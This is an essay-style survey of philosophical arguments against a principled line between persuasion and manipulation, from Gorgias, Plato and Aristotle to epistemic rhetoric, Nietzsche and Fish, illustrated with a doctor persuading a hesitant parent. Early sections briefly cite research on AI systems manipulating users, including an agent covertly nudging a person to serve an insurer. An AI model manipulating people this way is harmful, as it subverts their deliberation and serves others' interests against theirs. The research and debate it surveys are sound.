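# Skeptical denials of a principled line between persuasion and manipulation

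## The line and the ways of denying it

Persuasion and manipulation are both ways of getting people to believe or do something without forcing them. Most people treat the two as different in kind, with persuasion working through a person's judgment and manipulation working around or against it. Medical ethics, democratic theory and the new rules on persuasive AI all rely on this distinction. A minority of writers, from the Greek sophists to philosophers working today, reject it, but they give different reasons and do not all deny the same thing.

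The usual vocabulary has four terms. Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering reasons or evidence that they can assess for themselves. Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Manipulation is harder to define, and writers mostly define it by exclusion, as influence, usually of a kind people condemn, that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. In *An Elusive Concept*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) describes rational persuasion, deception and coercion as the three poles around which discussion of manipulation turns. He dates the first recorded English use of the word in this psychological sense to 1828, and says philosophers began writing papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. He traces the much older intuition behind it at least to Plato's contrast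 between reasoned dialogue and rhetoric.

Researchers disagree even about whether deception is always a kind of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), classes deception as a special case of manipulation. Cohen disagrees. He imagines a grumpy man who falsely tells a stranger that he has no idea whether the street leads to the market, simply to avoid a conversation. Cohen sees no manipulation in this lie, because the man takes no interest in how the stranger's mind works and wants nothing from him.

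Examples of ordinary tactics explain the word "manipulation" better than definitions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya by argument and is unwilling to threaten her. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her feel guilty for preferring her own plan, or nag her until she gives in. People readily call all three tactics manipulation, but making Tonya feel guilty may be fair if her plan is seriously immoral. The tactics also have little in common on the surface, since exaggeration works best when Tonya doesn't notice it and nagging is always obvious.

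That variety helps explain why accounts of manipulation fall into three standard families. One holds that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people think or do without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. Another holds that it tricks people into a mistake, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. The third treats manipulation as pressure, which leaves people worse off for refusing, but not so much that refusing would be unreasonable. Exaggeration looks like a trick, nagging looks like pressure, and a guilt trip could be either.

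### What a line would have to do

In *Online manipulation*, the philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk (2022) call the task of separating manipulation from related kinds of influence the "demarcation problem". They point out that defining manipulation as whatever influence is neither persuasion nor coercion does not solve the problem, because nobody understands persuasion or coercion very well either.

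A line between persuasion and manipulation is principled if it meets three conditions. First, it sorts clear cases correctly, so that Iago's campaign to make Othello suspect his wife counts as manipulation and a friend's accurate directions to the station count as persuasion. Second, it rests on a describable difference between the two kinds of influence. Third, people who disagree about the outcome can still apply it, so a voter could recognise manipulation by the candidate she supports.

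Agreement between people who want different outcomes is probably the hardest of these to secure, because "manipulation" is normally an accusation. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would guarantee that it is always bad, but Jongepier and Klenk report the philosopher Allen Wood's argument that the word would then be much less useful in moral explanation. When people say that social media is objectionable because it is manipulative, they mean to give a reason for the objection, and under that definition they would only be repeating it.

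A principled line can be blurry. Jongepier and Klenk adapt a comparison with mountains. Geologists study mountains even though high ground fades into hills and no natural set of conditions settles exactly what counts as a mountain. Puzzling cases alone therefore do little to support the skeptic. She needs to show that the apparently clear cases are unclear too, that nothing describable separates the clear cases of persuasion from those of manipulation, or that people sort cases by whether they like the result.

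Denying the line is also different from saying that manipulation is hard to detect. A forged painting may fool every expert and still be a forgery, because there is a fact about who painted it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the detection problem for AI agents, which are systems that take actions for their users. It defines persuasion as an open appeal to conscious deliberation and manipulation as covert subversion of a person's decision-making, and says that current frameworks do not reliably tell the two apart. One of its examples is an agent that prompts a person to stand up. The prompt may serve the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. The user sees the same message in both cases, but under these definitions the cases still differ.

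The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly sets out the distinction experts usually draw between manipulation and rational persuasion, then acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence in practice. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, comes closer to the skeptics without joining them. Several scholars had argued that manipulation is always hidden, but Klenk argues that it is sometimes overt, and that admitting this makes the distinction between manipulation and other social influence problematic. He therefore rejects hiddenness as the dividing line and looks for a better account of manipulation to replace it.

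### A doctor and a hesitant parent

Suppose a father brings his daughter for a check-up and is unsure about a vaccine. The doctor wants him to agree to it. She cites true risk figures, framing them as the share of children who come through safely rather than the share who come to harm. She also tells him the true story of a child she treated who caught the disease and nearly died. She speaks warmly throughout.

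Real consultations look much like this. Navin (2016), in *The Ethics of Vaccination Nudges in Pediatric Practice*, discusses such framing as a nudge, a way of presenting a choice that predictably steers people without removing options or changing incentives much. In his sample wording, the doctor says that hundreds of millions of children receive vaccines every year and that "over 99.999 %" of them have no serious complications. The doctor could instead have said that hundreds of those hundreds of millions suffer serious complications every year. Navin treats the two statements as factually equivalent. On stories and warmth, Jonathan Weinkle, the chief medical officer of a Pittsburgh health center, says in CIDRAP News' *How physicians are rethinking vaccine conversations in an age of doubt*, "Data doesn't change minds. Stories and relationships change minds."

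Small changes in wording go along with large differences in how parents respond. Navin reports research by Douglas Opel and colleagues, who compared doctors who presumed that the child would get the shots ("Well, we have to do some shots") with doctors who asked what the parent wanted to do. Parents resisted in 26% of the presumptive conversations and in 83% of the others. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Talking with vaccine hesitant parents* reports the finding to its members. The gap probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because Opel's group counted "You're still declining shots?" among the questions that invite participation, and a doctor would hardly ask that of a parent who had never declined.

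In the father's visit, the risk figures look most like persuasion rather than manipulation, because they are evidence he can check, although the doctor chose which ones to mention.

The survival framing is harder to classify. If the father would have decided differently had the doctor put the same facts the other way round, something besides the facts moved him, and a bypassing account gives us reason to suspect manipulation. One defence is that the doctor had to use some wording, and that even if she gave both versions, one would have to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers this defence with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle Jones to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The example shows that deliberate influence isn't always justified just because some influence is unavoidable.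 It doesn't settle whether the doctor's wording is manipulation, though, because Jones could have refrained from shoving, while the doctor has no neutral wording available.

Whether the story is manipulative depends on how it affects the father. One case is weak evidence about how often children fall ill, and if the story leaves him with a fear out of proportion to the danger, it counts as manipulation on a trickery account. But many parents have never seen the diseases that vaccines prevent, and a true story may give him a more accurate sense of a danger he had known only as a statistic. On Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, as Cohen quotes it, the answer depends on whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's decision-making.

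The doctor's warmth is no reason to vaccinate anyone, though it may be evidence that she cares about the child's interests. It could also become pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites a case that the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count as manipulation, in which a patient takes a drug because his physician has made clear that he or she will be upset if the patient doesn't. The father may be in a similar position if he feels that refusing would let the doctor down.

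Now suppose a second practitioner wants to talk the father out of the vaccine. He uses the loss wording, which is just as true, and mentions the hundreds of millions of unharmed children. He tells the true story of one child who had a serious complication, and he is just as kind. Many people who found nothing wrong with the doctor will want to call this manipulation. To justify that, they need to point to a difference in the influence itself, and they can say that the doctor leaves the father with a truer picture of the risks. But a person who believes vaccines are dangerous will apply the same standard and reach the opposite verdict. Defenders of the line can reply that this person has the facts wrong, which is different from having no standard. Whether that reply is good enough is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

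### Six denials

The oldest denial goes back to Gorgias, a Greek teacher of rhetoric. On this view, speech is a force that acts on the mind roughly as drugs act on the body, so the doctor's figures and her tone of voice are both simply causes of the father's consent.

Some theorists of rhetoric hold instead that people arrive at truths, and at shared standards for what counts as a reason, through persuasion. If so, there may be no standard independent of persuasion for accepting the figures as evidence and dismissing the story as mere effect.

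According to the ubiquity argument, reasons are different from tone, order and repetition, but all persuasion uses both, so the presence of non-rational influence cannot distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Cohen notes that people dress smartly for job interviews, and that "Go on, do as you said!" may be a command, a plea or a sneer, depending on the delivery. If such influence were enough for manipulation, he observes, all language would be manipulation. He considers that absurd and concludes that the bypassing definition is wrong. A skeptic can accept the same examples and conclude instead that there is no principled line between persuasion and manipulation.

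According to the political denial, people in power decide where the line between persuasion and manipulation falls. For example, a ministry describes its own campaign as public information and its opponents' campaign as manipulation. On this view, the labels reflect who had the power to apply them.

Other critics argue that the concept of manipulation is too vague, too much a matter of degree, or too dependent on prior moral judgment to mark a boundary. Cohen gives another example: "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the couple, the same words may be a fair reminder of what is at stake, emotional pressure, or an outright threat.

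The most recent denial concerns AI. Most philosophers think manipulators must act intentionally. Jongepier and Klenk cite Marcia Baron's observation that it would be strange to apologise for unintentionally manipulating someone. If a chatbot has no intentions, either it cannot manipulate or manipulation needs to be redefined. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether terms such as persuasion and manipulation apply to a system's output when no human user intended the influence.

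These positions are logically independent, and some of them conflict, so adding them together does not produce one stronger case. Someone may find the concept of manipulation hopelessly vague and still think that truth has nothing to do with persuasion. A person who argues that chatbots cannot manipulate because they have no intentions assumes that humans can, and so accepts a line for the human case. The ubiquity argument conflicts with the view that speech is only force, because it depends on a contrast between reasons and everything else that moves people, which that view rejects. The political critic also usually wants to say that powerful people apply the label unfairly, which is difficult to say if no application of it could be fairer than another.

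### What depends on the answer

Consent is the most immediate issue. Medical treatment requires voluntary and informed agreement, and many medical ethicists hold that manipulated agreement does not qualify. If nothing separates manipulation from persuasion, the father's agreement is either suspect because the doctor influenced him at all, or safe from that objection however she influenced him. Navin avoids the choice by calling manipulation and autonomy contested concepts and arguing that some vaccination nudges may be justified even if they undermine parents' autonomy, because they benefit the child and other people. A similar worry arises for elections. Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in Politics* that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends.

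Blame also depends on the line. Someone who says "she manipulated me" is accusing her, and often partly excusing themselves. If being manipulated were no different from being convinced, it is hard to see what the complaint would add to regret at having changed one's mind.

A state that protects persuasion as free speech but restricts manipulation has to tell them apart. If it cannot, officials may use the restriction against any speech that is too effective. But dropping the restriction may leave people without protection from tactics that nearly everyone condemns. Lawmakers could try to avoid the problem by targeting falsehood, secrecy or harm instead.

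Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues note. Their study distinguishes the harm of the outcome from the harm of the process, which they think manipulation always involves because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate. In experiments with 10,101 participants, they counted a model's manipulative cues and separately measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because the changes might come from persuasive cues as well as manipulative ones. A regulator who wanted to forbid only the manipulative influence would need a way to separate it from the rest.

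## Gorgias on the power of speech, and the answers of Plato and Aristotle

The oldest denial comes from Gorgias, who was born in Leontini in Sicily around 485 BCE and made his living as a travelling speaker and teacher. He came to Athens as an ambassador in 427 and, by ancient accounts, astonished the Athenians with his style. His argument for treating speech as a force survives in the *Encomium of Helen* (translated by George Kennedy, 1972), a short display piece. It defends Helen of Troy, whom the Greeks blamed for the war that followed when she left her husband Menelaus and sailed away with Paris.

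### The defence of Helen

Gorgias lists four possible causes of Helen's journey: the will of the gods or fate, abduction by force, persuasion by speech, and love. He argues that she is blameless in every case.

Gorgias begins with the easy cases. A human being cannot hinder a god, because the stronger rules the weaker, so if a god sent Helen to Troy, the god is to blame. If Paris abducted her, he wronged her. Engler (2025), in *Helen's argumentative coherence and the didactic element of Gorgias' rhetoric*, points out that both cases rely on a principle Gorgias never states, that nobody is responsible for what they do under coercion. His audience would have accepted it without argument. To excuse Helen in the harder cases, Gorgias then has to show that speech and love are also coercion.

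Gorgias starts his argument about speech with its effects on feeling. In section 8 he calls speech "a powerful lord" that has a tiny, invisible body yet can stop fear, remove grief, create joy and increase pity. Poetry, which he defines as speech with metre, makes listeners shudder and weep over the fortunes of strangers. Incantations, he says, change people's opinions by a kind of witchcraft.

In section 11, Gorgias explains why people are so easy to persuade. If everyone remembered the whole past, understood the present and foresaw the future, speech would be less powerful. Since nobody does, most people on most subjects rely on opinion, which he calls slippery and insecure. He claims that everyone who persuades does so by "molding a false argument".

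Gorgias concludes in section 12 that speech compelled Helen's soul, so the persuader did wrong and people blame her unjustly. In section 14 he compares speech to drugs. Different drugs draw out different bodily fluids, and some cure an illness while others kill. Speeches likewise cause grief, pleasure, fear or courage, and some bewitch the soul with "a kind of evil persuasion".

Gorgias argues that love enters through the eyes. Soldiers who see enemy armour sometimes run as if the danger had already reached them, and the sight of Paris may have affected Helen in the same way. If love is a god, she could not have resisted it, and if it is a disease, her love was a misfortune.

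Gorgias's skepticism about the line rests on Section 13, where he gives three examples of persuasion freely shaping the soul, all involving argument. Astronomers replace one opinion with another, making incredible things seem true. In the courts, a speech written with skill but without regard for truth sways a large crowd. Philosophers' disputes show how quick thinking can make a belief easy to change. Poetry and spells alone would not threaten the idea of rational persuasion, because anyone can agree that a lament works on the feelings and still think that a proof is different.

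Futter (2011), in *Gorgias and the Psychology of Persuasion*, proposes how argument could work by the same mechanism as poetry. Someone who hears that Brutus was taller than Julius and Julius taller than Anthony concludes that Brutus was taller than Anthony. The conclusion seems to fit the premises, and this sense of fit compels belief. Futter suggests that for Gorgias the sense of fit is a kind of aesthetic response, like hearing that a line of verse scans. He admits that Gorgias never discusses the point explicitly, and he infers it mainly from the order of the examples.

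Even if Futter is right about the psychology, the skeptic needs a further argument. A bad argument can produce the same sense of fit as a good one, but the conclusion about Brutus follows from its premises whether or not anyone feels that it does. Two arguments may therefore affect a listener through the same mechanism even though only one gives him a reason.

### Compulsion or strong influence

Copyists garbled the Greek of section 12, the passage that should show how strong Gorgias's claim is. In Kennedy's translation, persuasion resembles necessity but "does not have the same power". Another translation, *Gorgias' Helen*, marks gaps in the passage, followed by "it has the same power". Kathleen Freeman's summary of the *Encomium on Helen* (1948) treats persuasion by speech as equivalent to abduction by force. Futter calls the passage "hopelessly corrupt", but favours a restoration on which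 persuasion lacks the outward form of necessity but has its power. The stronger reading is probably right, because if persuasion were weaker than force, Helen might have resisted, and Gorgias's defence of her would fail.

Greeks normally treated persuasion and force as opposites. Engler cites Herodotus's story of the Athenian general Themistocles, who told the people of Andros that he had come with two gods, Persuasion and Necessity, meaning that the Athenians would use force if talk failed. Gorgias had to show that persuasion and force are the same thing.

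Gorgias's examples show that speech often changes people's feelings and opinions, but not that it compels them, since compulsion requires that the listener could not have resisted. The courtroom example even counts against him, because opposing speakers address the same jurors and at least one of them fails. Jurors who hear the same speeches also disagree with each other. According to Plato's *Apology*, Socrates would have gone free if thirty of his jurors had voted the other way. Gorgias could answer that different souls react differently to the same drug. But then "compelled" only means that something caused the vote, which is equally true of a juror who weighed the evidence carefully.

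The drug comparison has another weakness, because section 11 makes the power of speech depend on ignorance. *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (2024), a chapter on what Plato took from the historical Gorgias, infers that no words could have moved Helen if she had known what awaited her at Troy. Drugs don't depend on ignorance in this way, since arsenic kills chemists too. If speech loses its power over people who know the subject, then their knowledge must affect them in some way other than by overpowering them.

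Futter limits the claim, making it more plausible, by distinguishing persuading someone that something is true from persuading them to act. In Plato's *Philebus*, a character reports often hearing Gorgias say that persuasion makes everything its slave willingly and without force, which seems to contradict the *Encomium*. To reconcile the two, Futter proposes that persuasion may necessitate the belief while the action that follows remains voluntary.

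This is partly right, since people usually can't choose what to believe. A father who looks at sound figures on vaccine safety may be unable to doubt them, and nobody has wronged him. But if only the belief is compelled, Helen still acted willingly, and Gorgias needs a different excuse for her.

### Who is left to blame

If all persuasion compels, Helen's accusers are as blameless as she is, because they got their low opinion of her from the poets. Paris would be excused too, since he presumably took Helen because he loved her, and Gorgias has argued that love excuses. Engler asks whether Gorgias is himself being unjust when he persuades his audience. Gorgias wants to move the blame from the persuaded to the persuader, but his principle excuses nearly all persuaders as well.

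Aristotle appears to reply directly in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and Engler reports an argument by Marco Zingano that Aristotle had the *Encomium* in mind. Aristotle says that an act is compulsory when its source lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. He argues that if pleasant and noble things also compelled us, every act would be compulsory, because people do everything for the sake of such things. He adds that people who use this excuse take credit for their noble acts but blame the attraction of pleasant things for their shameful ones.

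Aristotle does allow a different excuse that suits some victims of persuasion. People act involuntarily if they are ignorant of the particular circumstances and regret the act once they find out. Helen could have used this excuse if Paris had falsely told her that her husband was dead, and in the *Iliad* she does regret going. She could not have used it if he had only convinced her that running away with him was a good idea, because Aristotle does not excuse ignorance of what one ought to do. Gorgias says that speech "persuaded her and deceived her heart", as if these were one event. Aristotle's account separates them and would excuse Helen only if she was deceived about the circumstances.

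### Medicine and poison

The phrase "evil persuasion" suggests that Gorgias does not think all persuasion is equally bad. The Greek word *pharmakon* covered both medicines and poisons. In his Polish article on the *Encomium*, *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, Łapiński (2025) translates it with a neutral term to keep both senses. A doctor and a poisoner may use the same substance with different effects on the body. Similarly, Gorgias can say that some speeches heal and others harm while holding that they all work in the same way.

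This leaves a distinction by effect but not by kind, and drawing it requires a standard of health for the soul. Gorgias gives one in his opening sentence, where he says that wisdom suits a soul and truth suits a speech. But he then says that all persuaders use false arguments, so no persuasive speech could meet that standard. The distinction also cannot settle a dispute like the one between the doctor and the practitioner who opposes vaccines, since each would call the other the poisoner.

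### Was he serious?

Gorgias ends the speech by calling it a praise of Helen and, in Kennedy's translation, "a diversion to myself". Others translate the final noun, *paignion*, as "plaything". Bustos de Lezica, in *Comic and Serious in Gorgias' Encomium of Helen*, notes that the phrase has puzzled scholars, who interpret it in different ways. Clever defences of unlikely causes were a recognised entertainment, and Barnes (2022), in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, mentions mock praises of salt, mice and pebbles. Futter doubts the stated aim of freeing Helen from blame but thinks the speech still makes a serious point about persuasion. Engler sees it as a lesson in making the weaker side of a case the stronger.

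Whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on whether Gorgias believed it. The speech is also a test of its own thesis. If someone enjoys it, sees what is wrong with it and still blames Helen, that is evidence that artful speech doesn't compel its audience.

The *Encomium*'s claim that speech can do anything to a listener is harder to reconcile with Gorgias's other famous work, *On Not Being*, which survives only in two later paraphrases. There he argues that nothing exists, that if anything did, nobody could know it, and that if anyone could know it, they could not communicate it to anyone else. Words are not the things they stand for, so a speaker who says "red" conveys a sound, not a colour.

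Barnes thinks the two works fit together. Near the end of one paraphrase, Gorgias grants that speech might exist separately if people take it in through some organ other than those that perceive visible objects. Barnes thinks Gorgias identifies that organ in the *Encomium* as opinion, through which speech reaches the soul as visible things reach it through sight. Gorgias even writes of "the eyes of opinion". Barnes reads the denial of communication as ironic, a way of pressing listeners to explain how words work. Łapiński takes the skepticism more at face value and argues that if the truth is out of reach, a speaker need not feel obliged to tell it. He also reports Alexander Mourelatos's reading, in which words do not refer to things at all and the command "stop" works much like physically holding someone back.

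Mourelatos's reading would give the skeptic a very strong position, which has some appeal for the modern theorists who revived the sophists. If words only produce effects, the father learns nothing about vaccines from the doctor's figures, and there is no rational persuasion to contrast with manipulation. But this view contradicts the rest of the *Encomium*, where Gorgias says that persuaders use false arguments and that knowledge would protect their listeners. Both claims assume that speech can say something true or false.

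### Plato on teaching, flattery and medicine

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the character Gorgias boasts that anyone who can persuade a crowd will have the doctor as a slave. He also says he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused to drink their medicine or submit to surgery, and that he persuaded them using only rhetoric when his brother could not.

Socrates does not dispute these successes, but asks whether the listeners end up with knowledge or only belief. The two differ because only belief can be false, and persuasion can produce either. Someone who teaches arithmetic persuades his pupils, and they end up knowing it. Gorgias agrees that an orator in court produces belief without knowledge, and Socrates adds that nobody could teach a large crowd such important matters in a short time. Socrates also argues that being more persuasive than a doctor "in a crowd"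 means being more persuasive among people who know nothing about health. An audience of doctors would prefer the doctor.

This is a good reply to the *Encomium*. It grants that speech has power over opinion but denies that all persuasion works that way, and it relies on a contrast between opinion and knowledge that Gorgias had already drawn. But Plato's distinction is an odd one for anyone worried about manipulation, because it puts nearly everyone who accepts honest expert advice in the same group as a juror fooled by a clever advocate. The father who hears accurate risk figures, for example, has some reason to believe the doctor, but he does not come to know much about vaccines in one visit.

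Socrates also calls rhetoric a form of flattery. A pastry cook imitates a doctor by offering food that pleases, without caring whether it is good for the body, and rhetoric imitates justice in the same way. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children over who understood food, he says, the doctor would starve. Socrates judges speakers by whether they aim at their listeners' good or only at pleasing them.

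Only one of the two criticisms applies to the way Gorgias persuaded his patients. They took their medicine without understanding it, so he had not taught them anything. But he was getting them to do what was good for them, which is not flattery as Socrates describes it. The same is true of the warm and reassuring doctor who gets the father to agree, and it is not clear from the *Gorgias* how to judge her.

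In the *Phaedrus*, Plato describes a rhetoric he could accept. Socrates complains that Gorgias and another teacher, Tisias, valued probabilities above truth and made small things seem great. A real art of speaking, he argues, requires knowledge of the subject. Even a deceiver needs it, because deception moves people in small steps from one thing to another that resembles it, and only someone who knows the truth can do this reliably. Speakers must also know souls as doctors know bodies. They have to learn what kinds of soul there are, which speeches persuade which kind, and when to speak or keep silent.

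Plato has by this point taken over much of the drug comparison. In his version, speech acts on souls, and an expert prescribes different speeches for different souls. He adds that the expert must know the truth. But on his own account the same knowledge would make someone an excellent liar, so it can't be what separates the honest speaker from the dishonest one. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tries to solve this problem by arguing that anyone who has learned what justice is will be just and will never wish to do wrong. Aristotle thought that being good takes more than knowledge, and he looked for the difference in what the speaker is trying to do.

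### Aristotle on proof, emotion and the sophist

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle complains that earlier handbooks taught speakers to stir up jurors and neglected proof. Moving a juror to anger or pity, he says, is like bending a carpenter's rule before using it. His own art centers on the enthymeme, an argument from things the audience already accepts, often with a step left out. To show that Dorieus won a crown, a speaker only has to say that he won at Olympia, since everyone knows the prize there is a crown.

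Aristotle thinks proof persuades best, because people are most convinced when they believe that someone has demonstrated the point. He is far more optimistic about opinion than Gorgias, holding that people "have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true" and usually arrive at it. His claim about proof needs experimental testing, and he had no experiments. It also depends on what listeners believe someone has demonstrated, and a fallacy can give them that belief too.

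Later in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle counts emotion among the means of persuasion, alongside argument and the speaker's character, and defines emotions as feelings that change people in ways that affect their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* notes that philosophers have seen in his treatment an early version of the view that emotions involve judgments. Anger, for example, is a response to an apparent slight. To make an audience angry at someone, a speaker has to make them think that person slighted them, and an opponent can reply that the person didn't.

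Gorgias's account leaves out that possibility of reply. It is often possible to argue someone out of anger, but not out of the effects of hemlock. The doctor's story about the child who nearly died may frighten the father, and on Aristotle's view it makes sense to ask whether the danger is as great as he fears. Gorgias is still right about some cases, such as the people he describes whose fear drives out all thought. Many people also stay afraid of spiders they know are harmless.

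Aristotle makes his most awkward remark at the end of his first chapter (1355b), where he says that what makes someone a sophist is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose". Greek had separate names for the honest arguer and the sophist in dialectic, the practice of arguing by question and answer, but in rhetoric it used one word, "rhetorician", for both the person with the skill and the person with the bad purpose.

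The character Gorgias had already made a similar point in Plato's *Gorgias*, arguing that cities should not blame a teacher of rhetoric when a pupil misuses the skill. An ancient commentator on the dialogue wrote that, for both Gorgias and Aristotle, good and corrupt orators have the same knowledge but choose differently. Hill, in *The Amorality of Aristotle's Rhetoric*, reports that most commentators read Aristotle's treatise as morally neutral, though a minority find a moral commitment in some or all of it.

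So Aristotle does make a concession, because if honest and dishonest speakers have the same skill, nobody could list techniques that only manipulators use. But in the same passage he distinguishes real means of persuasion from apparent ones, as he distinguishes a valid deduction from one that only looks valid. That difference lies in the argument, whatever the speaker intends, since an honest person can offer a fallacy by mistake and a sophist can use a sound argument when it suits him.

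Purpose is also easier to agree on than effect. People who disagree about vaccines could still agree that a speaker did not believe his own figures. The drawback is that, by Aristotle's test, no sincere speaker is a sophist. If the practitioner who opposes vaccines believes what he tells the father, he is not a sophist, however badly he misjudges the risks. Someone reading a transcript of their conversation might find a bad argument, but could not tell from it whether he knew the argument was bad.

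## The view that truth is made through persuasion

Plato and Aristotle answered Gorgias by judging speakers by a standard outside persuasion, such as knowledge or real proof. Many people still draw the line this way. They hold that telling a parent the true risks of a vaccine is persuasion, and that leading the parent to a false belief about those risks is manipulation. If a practitioner who opposes vaccines applies the same standard and reaches the opposite verdict, people who hold this view reply that he has the facts wrong.

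Some modern theorists reject that reply. They hold that people settle what is true by persuading each other, rather than finding out the truth first and then persuading others of it. On this view, to say that the practitioner has the facts wrong means only that his side has so far lost the argument. Such views are called epistemic rhetoric, the thesis that rhetoric helps to produce knowledge or truth and does not merely transmit it.

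### Scott's argument from uncertainty

Robert L. Scott, an American scholar of speech communication, began the modern debate with his essay "On Viewing Rhetoric as Epistemic" (1967). He objected to the idea that a speaker first knows the truth and then uses rhetoric to make an audience accept it.

Scott's argument starts from certainty. According to RhetorClick's entry *On Viewing Rhetoric as Epistemic*, he drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of analytic arguments, the kind found in a traditional syllogism, whose conclusions add nothing to their premises. Such arguments are certain, but no one can learn anything new about a changing world from them. In Toulmin's example, someone checks that each of Jack's sisters has red hair and later concludes that Anne, one of the sisters, has red hair. But Anne may have dyed it in the meantime. That person can be certain only while looking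 at her, and then doesn't need the argument.

Questions about war, guilt or medical treatment also depend on changing circumstances, so nobody brings certain truth to a discussion of them. People still have to act, and they do so by testing competing claims against each other. Scott, following the debate theorists Douglas Ehninger and Wayne Brockriede, calls this "cooperative critical inquiry". He concludes that truth in these matters comes out of the exchange and does not precede it. In a passage quoted in Behr's *Communicating Christ to the Postmodern World* (2002), he describes truth as "something to be created moment by moment".

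Scott did not intend this view to excuse manipulation. He thought people who are sure of the truth see themselves as its instruments and deny responsibility for what they do in its name, while people who accept uncertainty have to tolerate other views and answer for their own choices.

The argument is sound until its last step, where Scott moves from what people can be certain of to what is true. Perhaps nobody knows whether Anne's hair is still red, but it has some colour, and a discussion won't change it. In "What Do You Mean, Rhetoric Is Epistemic?" (2004), William Harpine made the related complaint that writers on the subject equivocate on their main terms. Writers can equivocate on "certainty", for instance, because it can mean either a confident state of mind, which persuasion can produce, or freedom from error, which it can't.

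### Making claims true and finding out whether they are

Epistemic rhetoric covers a weak thesis, that people come to know things by arguing before an audience, and a strong one, that persuasion makes claims true. Writers can move between the two in a single sentence, as when *Rhetoric of Science* refers to discourse in the process of "creating, or, if one prefers, arriving at, scientific knowledge". Only the strong thesis, on which discourse creates knowledge, poses a problem for those who defend a principled line between persuasion and manipulation.

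The weak thesis is hard to deny. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* describes the philosopher John Hardwig's point that nobody can learn everything relevant to the truth of their beliefs alone, so people depend on experts. The father can't run a vaccine trial, so he relies on researchers who had to convince reviewers and regulators. Those arguments exposed mistakes that one person might have missed.

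Richard Cherwitz accepted this much in 1977 but denied that all rhetoric creates reality. Behr explains that Cherwitz thought no single speech has to amount to knowledge, because a series of speeches can test claims against a world that exists independently of them. With James Hikins he developed this into "rhetorical perspectivism", the view that people perceive one reality from different positions. For example, five witnesses may give five different accounts of one road accident. Cherwitz and Hikins also held that things have properties only through their relations to other things, but the reply to Scott doesn't depend on that theory. It requires only that the accident happened in some way that a witness could get wrong. Perspectivism explains why comparing the witnesses' accounts is worthwhile, though not which witness to believe.

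The strong thesis is true of some claims. If a rumour persuades enough depositors that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A jury's vote can make a defendant a convicted murderer, but it doesn't change who fired the gun. The strong thesis is also more plausible for values than for physical facts, and by 1976 Scott was writing that rhetoric aims at knowledge that is "social and ethical". Perhaps the question of how far a parent's wishes should count against public health has no answer beyond what people could come to agree on, but how often a vaccine causes seizures doesn't depend on agreement.

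The skeptic needs the strong thesis because the weak one depends on something like the line between persuasion and manipulation. Agreement among reviewers is evidence about a vaccine only if they were responding to reasons. If the manufacturer had frightened or flattered them into agreeing, the father could learn very little from their agreement.

Even the strong thesis would leave some ways of drawing the line. It would undermine accounts on which manipulation tricks people into mistakes, since there would be no independent truth for them to be mistaken about. It would weaken accounts based on pressure much less, because Irving's nagging wears Tonya down whether or not the plan he wants her to adopt is good.

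### Nietzsche and Fish on plain speech

Friedrich Nietzsche rejected the contrast between plain statements of fact and rhetoric. When he taught ancient rhetoric at Basel in the early 1870s, he told his students that there is no natural, unrhetorical language. He explained why in the essay "On Truth and Lies in a Nonmoral Sense" (1873). A nerve is stimulated, the mind turns the stimulus into an image, and a speaker turns the image into a sound. Nietzsche calls each of these leaps a metaphor. A general word such as "leaf" then leaves out the differences between the things it names. He writes that truths are "a mobile army of metaphors" that people have forgotten are metaphors.

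On this account, the doctor's figures are rhetorical too. "Serious complication" groups very different events, and someone had to decide where "serious" begins. Nietzsche is right that people choose such categories and that the choice can influence a listener. But once doctors have fixed the definition, they can't choose how many children fall under it. His example of the leaves also relies on the fact that leaves differ from each other.

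The American literary critic Stanley Fish revived the quarrel in his essay "Rhetoric", in *Doing What Comes Naturally* (1989). He contrasts "serious man", who thinks language should report an independent reality, with "rhetorical man", for whom reality is whatever a particular way of speaking makes available. Fish sides with rhetorical man and cites J. L. Austin, who first separated statements from acts such as promising but later treated stating as an act too. Austin's example was "France is hexagonal", which may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer.

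Ellis, reviewing Fish's *Doing What Comes Naturally* in *Doing something different* (1989), lists among Fish's conclusions that all knowledge is rhetorical, that principles are really preferences, and that a judge interpreting the law exercises power no less than a criminal using brute force. But Fish denies that this makes every judgment a matter of taste. According to the publisher's description of the book, he holds that judgments always depend on a context but are still authoritative, and even objective "in the only way that matters".

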